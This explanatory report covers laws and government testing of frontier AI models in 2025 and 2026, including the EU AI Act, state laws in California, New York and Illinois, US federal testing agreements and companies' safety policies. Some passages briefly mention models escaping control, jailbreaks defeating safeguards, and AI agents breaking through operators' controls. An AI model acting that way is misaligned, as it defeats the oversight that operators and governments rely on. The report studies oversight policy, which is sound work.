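Until August 2025, a Western developer that skipped a test or a system card usually broke at most a voluntary commitment. That month, the European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of the most capable models, and within a year California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws. Of the four laws, only the European one directly requires developers to test.

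| Law | Developers covered | Test | Report | Outsiders | Binding from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Those with models above 10²⁵ training operations | Required | To the regulator | Code signatories use outside evaluators unless an exception applies | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
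| California's SB 53 | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As the company's own framework provides | To the public, by release | Company discloses their involvement | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
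| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Disclosure, plus a yearly audit of compliance | January 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

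The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and other companies must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but remained subject to the Act.

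Much of the Code's safety chapter repeats what companies had promised at Seoul and to the White House, namely a framework with risk thresholds and a report on each major model. It goes further by requiring signatories to have independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The leading companies' own policies largely let them choose whether to use outside evaluators. The figure of 20 business days for testing also comes from the Code, and no disclosed testing window has clearly reached it.

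The public may see little of this, because signatories send their reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that European disclosures go to regulators, whereas California's appear on the company's website. A company could therefore test more thoroughly because of European law without outsiders learning anything new.

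The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. By November the Commission had held these powers for less than four months, too short a time to tell how it will use them.

### California's SB 53

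Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In the law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

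Most of the duties have a recognisable ancestor:

| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier promise | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with thresholds and safeguards | Seoul, 2024 | The company must comply with its own framework |
| Publish and justify changes to the framework | Seoul, 2024 | A limit of 30 days |
| Report each new model's risk assessments and their results | White House, 2023 | A deadline: the day of release |
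| Disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved | Seoul, 2024 ("how, if at all") | A statement for each model |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No direct counterpart at the White House or Seoul | A regular, confidential report |

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

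SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, outside evaluators and internal use, and then to summarise whatever assessments its framework called for. It does not prescribe a test, and a company that uses no outside evaluators would probably comply by saying so. The law also omits the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. But a company that has written that promise into its framework can now be fined up to $1 million for breaking it.

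This gives companies a reason to promise less, because an ambitious framework contains more rules to break. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and justify the change, which may embarrass it but does not stop it. The fine is also a small deterrent, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report with facts such as the release date and intended uses, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

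SB 53 would have changed the 2025 arguments over system cards. A company can meet the law's reporting duty with a system card, but it must publish the card no later than the model's release. OpenAI published the system card for deep research 23 days after release, which would be a violation if the law covered the model. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, that would depend on whether the model's training, including all later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. This is a firmer test than a company's own label, although companies rarely publish the number of operations.

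Google's defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be weaker under SB 53, but might still succeed. The law says a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, even if it calls the release experimental. The definition excludes access given primarily for "developing or evaluating" the model, and Google had said it made experimental releases to gather feedback and improve its models. But Google would find it hard to argue that hundreds of millions of free users had access mainly for that purpose.

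Companies can still withhold information from the published documents, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under the White House text, they could decide what was "responsible" to disclose. The law narrows that discretion, but companies keep some of it because trade secrets are a broad category.

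Because the law defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, a company can use a new model internally without publishing a report. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, but they give the state some information about models that are in use inside a company before their public release.

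### Who checks compliance in California?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify what companies report, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough." Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law secures only "disclosure of intentions", while managing catastrophic risk would require verified compliance.

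*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, defends the law's design. It argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to fix good rules in advance, that companies hold much of the expertise, and that making companies disclose their practices produces evidence for better rules later. In the report's account, government bodies then verify the companies' claims, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' reports.

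The law's first year has so far produced little public evidence of compliance. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and the reports on internal use are confidential. Outsiders can check only whether a company published something at release. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 is an obvious case to check, because the company released it in July 2026 without a system card. The missing card does not prove a violation, because the law accepts the same information in any document on the company's website. SpaceXAI broke the law if the law covers Grok 4.5 and the company had published nothing equivalent by launch.

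SB 53 also makes the testing norm harder to observe. A large developer that publishes a report on launch day in 2026 may be doing so only to avoid a fine. Steps beyond the legal minimum, such as giving evaluators more time or publishing their methods, are now better evidence of what companies feel obliged to do.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments replaced much of the original text with language from California's law,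 including the definition of the models covered, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that several original provisions survived. For example, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. When Hochul signed the act, her office gave the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

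Outside audits took longer to become law. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them and prohibited some deployments. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final text dropped this requirement. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

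SB 315 copies its list of ten subjects for the framework, and most of its rules for the release report, almost word for word from SB 53. It is stricter in other areas, requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, and allowing a repeat violation to cost three times as much as a first one. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay fees towards the cost of administering the law. The start date for the release report is uncertain. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028, but the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives no date.

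In that version, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. An investor such as Microsoft therefore could not audit OpenAI. Auditors may see unredacted documents, though the company can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict their notes. They must report any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

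Such an audit could verify claims that outsiders had to take on trust in 2025, such as Google's and OpenAI's statements that they had tested a model before launch, because an auditor could look at the records. But the audit covers compliance, not how dangerous the model is. If a company's framework promises a single multiple-choice test on biology, and the company runs it and reports the score, the auditor could find the company fully compliant even if every biologist thought the test far too easy. Because audits are yearly, the public may also have been using a model for months before an auditor checks how the company assessed it.

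Illinois legislators passed the bill almost unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it. On the day it passed the Illinois House, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three states' laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Lawmakers had earlier copied those laws from companies' own promises. OpenAI's support is some evidence that it accepts the duty to report, but weaker evidence that the duty is much of a burden to it, since a company that already publishes system cards gains when its competitors have to do the same.

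The states' threshold is ten times the European one, so their laws cover fewer models. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models had passed it, and that analysts project about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer that achieves dangerous capabilities with less computing power falls outside all three laws.

### China's assessments before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which date from 2023, require providers of services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment before release and register their algorithms with the authorities. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026), a column first published by Forbes, describes an institutional resemblance to American testing, since both governments want to examine models before release. It also stresses that the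 Chinese system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision.

In China, a model's potential influence on public opinion triggers an assessment, whatever its capabilities. A public chatbot that discusses politics needs one even if it cannot provide useful information about pathogens. A model sold only to a few companies might be excellent at finding security holes and still fall outside the rule, because it has no influence on public opinion. A provider can also test for dangerous capabilities during its assessment, but the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers them. China required assessments before release two years before the European duties began, but this is little evidence of whether its developers test for dangerous capabilities.

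### The proposal for mandatory federal review

The American AI Security Act would give the federal government the right to examine a model before release, which none of the American state laws does. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

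The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend that once by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations, and a substantially modified model would need a new review. By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides only for voluntary access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

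Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that outside evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. Anthropic launched Claude 3 before the British institute could test it, which supports his point about voluntary testing. Gottheimer denied that the bill was about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

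Months before the bill appeared, some people were already objecting that government review before release would cause delays. In the May 2026 Forbes column, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warns that such oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley." IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts some review but wants it to take "a few days or a few weeks". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a 60-day review would have taken up much of the time between them. But a review of a few days could not include tests as thorough as UK AISI's longest, which take several weeks.

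Another objection is that an agency whose recommendations decide whether a product can launch has, in effect, the power to license it. The Forbes column warns of political interference unless Congress sets clear standards, deadlines and rights of appeal. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey prefers to start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Transparency avoids giving officials a veto, but it leaves the decision to launch with the company, even after an alarming test result.

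Other members of Congress have proposed a middle course, the Great American AI Act. This bipartisan draft from June 2026 would require published frameworks and audits by independent organisations under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI models for three years, which could suspend the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that no federal proposal for mandatory safeguards has become law.

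The American AI Security Act partly addresses the fear of delay by letting a developer release a model if the government misses its deadline. But an NSA without enough qualified staff would then lose its influence over the release of the models that take longest to test.

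## 2026: American and British government testing before release

The American AI Security Act would make compulsory the testing that the US government already does under voluntary agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements under President Biden, and President Trump could have ended the testing when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. His officials instead renamed the US AI Safety Institute, gave it a new purpose and signed agreements with more companies.

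### From AI safety to national security

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He presented the change as a break with regulation, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to CIO Dive. He still wanted the centre to evaluate models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. The centre stayed within NIST and became the industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025).

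The companies saw less change than the new name suggested, because the institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for skill in biology and cyberattacks. But the government now justified testing as a way to serve national security and compete with China, two aims that an administration opposed to regulation could support. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. Testing is harder to abolish now that two opposed administrations have defended it for different reasons.

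Companies began to report results that September. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and a similar post from Anthropic described the companies' work with CAISI and the British institute. According to NIST (2025), both companies reported concrete security improvements from the two institutes' evaluations. The AI Security Institute explained that the British testers included specialists in adversarial machine learning, who look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards so that its developer can strengthen them.

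All these accounts come from organisations with a reason to call the work a success. They still report more than NIST's 2024 account of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which said that most jailbreaks worked but mentioned no repair. Safeguard flaws are also convenient for testers to find, because a company can often fix them without postponing a launch.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release.

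Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, a kind of access UK AISI had asked for in 2024. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes assessments done after release, and NIST did not break it down, so it is unclear how often CAISI tested a model in time to affect its launch. Still, the total suggests that testing had become routine. In 2024, the two institutes had published joint results for only two models.

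NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no duty to wait for the results. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a company decides for itself how to respond to a worrying result. Meta is not among the companies it names. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing models that summer, so the agreements seem to have survived.

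The agreements came in the same spring as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. The model may explain why three more companies signed when they did, but it cannot explain why the government was testing models in the first place. CAISI can hardly have carried out more than 40 evaluations in the few weeks after Mythos appeared. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) interpreted the agreements as a change of direction at the White House, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, spoke of "a critical moment", but the official announcement refers to an action plan from the previous summer and does not mention Mythos. Mythos more plausibly influenced the executive order that Trump signed four weeks later, whose section on testing covers only cyber capabilities.

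### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, but he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director there, considered the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry, since Trump had otherwise signed "practically the same document".

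The testing provisions are in Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). They work as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
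2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on has reached the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners receive the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

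Every step is voluntary for the developer. The section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer gave its partners a model two weeks before the public launch, the government could get access 44 days before that launch. But 30 days is a maximum, unlike the 20 business days in the European code of practice, so an American developer could give the government three days and still comply with the order.

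The order created a second route into government testing, alongside CAISI's agreements, and put other agencies in charge of it. Those agencies must consult several bodies, including NIST, CAISI's parent body.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agencies | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Subject of the tests | Capabilities and risks that affect national security | Advanced cyber capabilities |
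| Timing of access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| What the government has made public | A press release | The order, but not the framework |

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

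The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, since they do not depend on funding from developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none. That omission also matters commercially, because a company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has an advantage.

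### The ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models

The government soon used stronger powers than the order gave it. The week after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". According to Transformer, the Commerce Department formally made the decision, imposing export controls on both Mythos and Fable.

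Accounts differ on how broad the measure was. Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard, reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The Congressional Research Service writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, and Transformer reports that the model went offline. These accounts are consistent if Anthropic could not reliably distinguish foreign users from American ones and had to cut off everyone, but this is an inference.

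CAISI had little say in the decision. It seems to have tested the model only days before the model went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But the decision came out of what Transformer describes as a struggle for influence among Sacks, senior White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

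In 2024, jailbreaks were found to work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there was no agreed consequence for such a finding, and Anthropic launched the model. There was still no agreed consequence in June 2026, but this time the government imposed one after launch. Neither case gave other developers a rule for predicting what would happen to their next model.

People with opposite views of regulation disliked this. Sacks warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut Trump's strategy for staying ahead (Axios, 29 June 2026). In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy, calling its oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They argued that the uncertainty was bad for both the industry and national security (Washington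 Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026).

### A voluntary framework that works like a licence?

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start using the framework. The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News asked about it on 10 September, and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

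A nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had meanwhile sued federal agencies for information about the AI testing framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

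*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It lists basic questions that the public could not answer in October, such as which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it.

There is a good case for his description. A developer that turns down a voluntary review has to consider what else the government might do, and in June every developer saw Anthropic lose its foreign customers within days of a launch. Transformer also reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, as a licensing authority would, whatever the order says about licences. BGR notes a related industry fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory.

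However, the order explicitly denies any such power, and no company is known to have suffered for declining a review. The government also acted against Anthropic through export controls, which it could have done without the framework. The word "licence" may even make the arrangement sound fairer than it is, because a company applying for a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, and there is no public sign that the framework allows either.

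If developers give the government early access because they fear what happened to Anthropic, their cooperation is weak evidence that they think they ought to. The government's conduct is better evidence of a norm. The administration now expects to examine companies' strongest models before release, although it came to office promising to free AI companies from such demands.

### Britain's access

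The export controls concerned customers, but foreign governments also test American models. In September, UK AISI found that its access to these models could depend on the US government as well as on the companies.

The first setback came when Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its most powerful model, with the institute. Bloomberg reported this but could not give a reason. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so at least one American company was still giving it early access.

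On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The British test of Astra does not necessarily conflict with that policy, because American testers may have seen the model first.

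Washington had asked the companies to let it test first, but had not asked them to exclude Britain permanently. If American testers finish only a few days before a launch, however, UK AISI may not have time for even its quickest tests before the public is using the model.

British officials played down the effect and insisted that the two governments were working closely together. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give the institute models before release. Neither the White House nor the companies had commented when Reuters relayed the story (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Two days later Conner still considered it unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

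The dispute lasted less than three weeks in public, but it exposed a weakness in Britain's position that dates from the Seoul commitments. They gave UK AISI no claim of its own to test American models, so it tests them by invitation. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. Keeping UK AISI out until after a launch would therefore have excluded the government tester with the stronger public record, though CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that nobody published.

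### More access, fewer public results

Between 5 May and 9 June, CAISI gained access to the models of three more companies. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

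The pause was not complete, since in July CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), in a letter to Lutnick, cites this assessment but also a report that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Kimi K3 was a foreign model, so publishing the assessment raised no confidentiality problem between CAISI and an American partner. The public has nothing from 2026 on unreleased American models comparable to the long technical reports of 2024.

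Publishing the details of a test can help an attacker or let a developer train its next model to pass. This is a reason to keep those details secret, but it does not explain why a government could not publish a summary, or at least a list of the models it has tested.

Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was needed to protect critical systems. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports to show how Chinese models compare with American ones and to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

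CAISI was in a poor position to defend itself. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting director of the centre. That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

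On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Critics feared that this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money (La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which has the fuller text). Both could turn out to be true, and unless the centre published its findings, outsiders would have no way to tell whether they had been altered.

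The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer estimates the centre's 2026 funds at closer to $15 million by counting half of a two-year loan. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, still only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The bill would also write the centre's role into law, making it harder for a future administration to close.

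CAISI still published some guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance covers "uninstructed" actions, in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Under the guidance, developers should assess the risks before they start a training run or an evaluation, and be able to shut an agent down quickly. The advice draws on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The public therefore gets some benefit from those tests, although the guidance doesn't include results for any model.

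In December officials and the companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact from September, announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year (The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked in comments to the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators. Companies can limit what a hired evaluator sees or stop using it, and under a voluntary agreement they can do the same to CAISSI.

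## 2026: what companies did when tests became costly

Under the voluntary agreements, government testers can warn a company about a model, but the company decides how to respond. Responding is a real sacrifice only when it delays a launch or turns customers away. Until 2025, the best-documented responses to test results were repairs and extra safeguards. In 2026 companies also limited, postponed and shelved models, although early in the year one of them withdrew a promise to pause.

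### Anthropic's revised policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were inadequate, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI had made a narrower allowance for competitors' conduct.

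The new policy separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from the more ambitious ones it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic continued to test its models and promised to publish more about them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic is not bound to reach, though it grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how a model's capabilities relate to the threats it might pose and the safeguards against them. In some circumstances outside experts must review this report with few or no redactions, but Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require one.

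Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on the tests. It had expected models to pass thresholds clearly, but its models came close to thresholds and no one could be sure whether they had crossed them. The models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial with human participants also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

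Anthropic also said it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

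In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, expected the revised policy to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been free to change its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

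The case against the revision is that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive. Anthropic's account partly supports this. The company says the old policy led it to develop filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have cost much more. On the other hand, a company that leaves in place a promise it cannot fulfil will eventually break or reinterpret it, and Anthropic at least announced the change in advance. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July.

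Compared with the 2023 version, the policy calls for Anthropic to explain its test results more fully but gives it more freedom to go ahead after a bad result.

### Three models that companies limited or withheld

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but the cost is hard to estimate because selected customers can also pay, a large model is expensive to run for a mass market, and news that a model is too dangerous for general release advertises its abilities. The restriction did not last long for this family of models, since in June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of the later Mythos 5.

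OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities Critical, the highest level in its framework, and limited them when it released the model in September. The limits probably cost it some business with security researchers and others who have legitimate uses for a strong hacking tool, but most customers could still buy the model. OpenAI also had a self-interested reason for caution, because the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, days after a launch, and a serious attack carried out with Astra could have brought similar measures.

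The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, ruled out further development of a model that still scored critical after safeguards. Releasing Astra with limits is compatible with that rule if the limits lower the risk enough. The rating led OpenAI to change what it sold, but whether the change was sufficient depends on how well the limits work.

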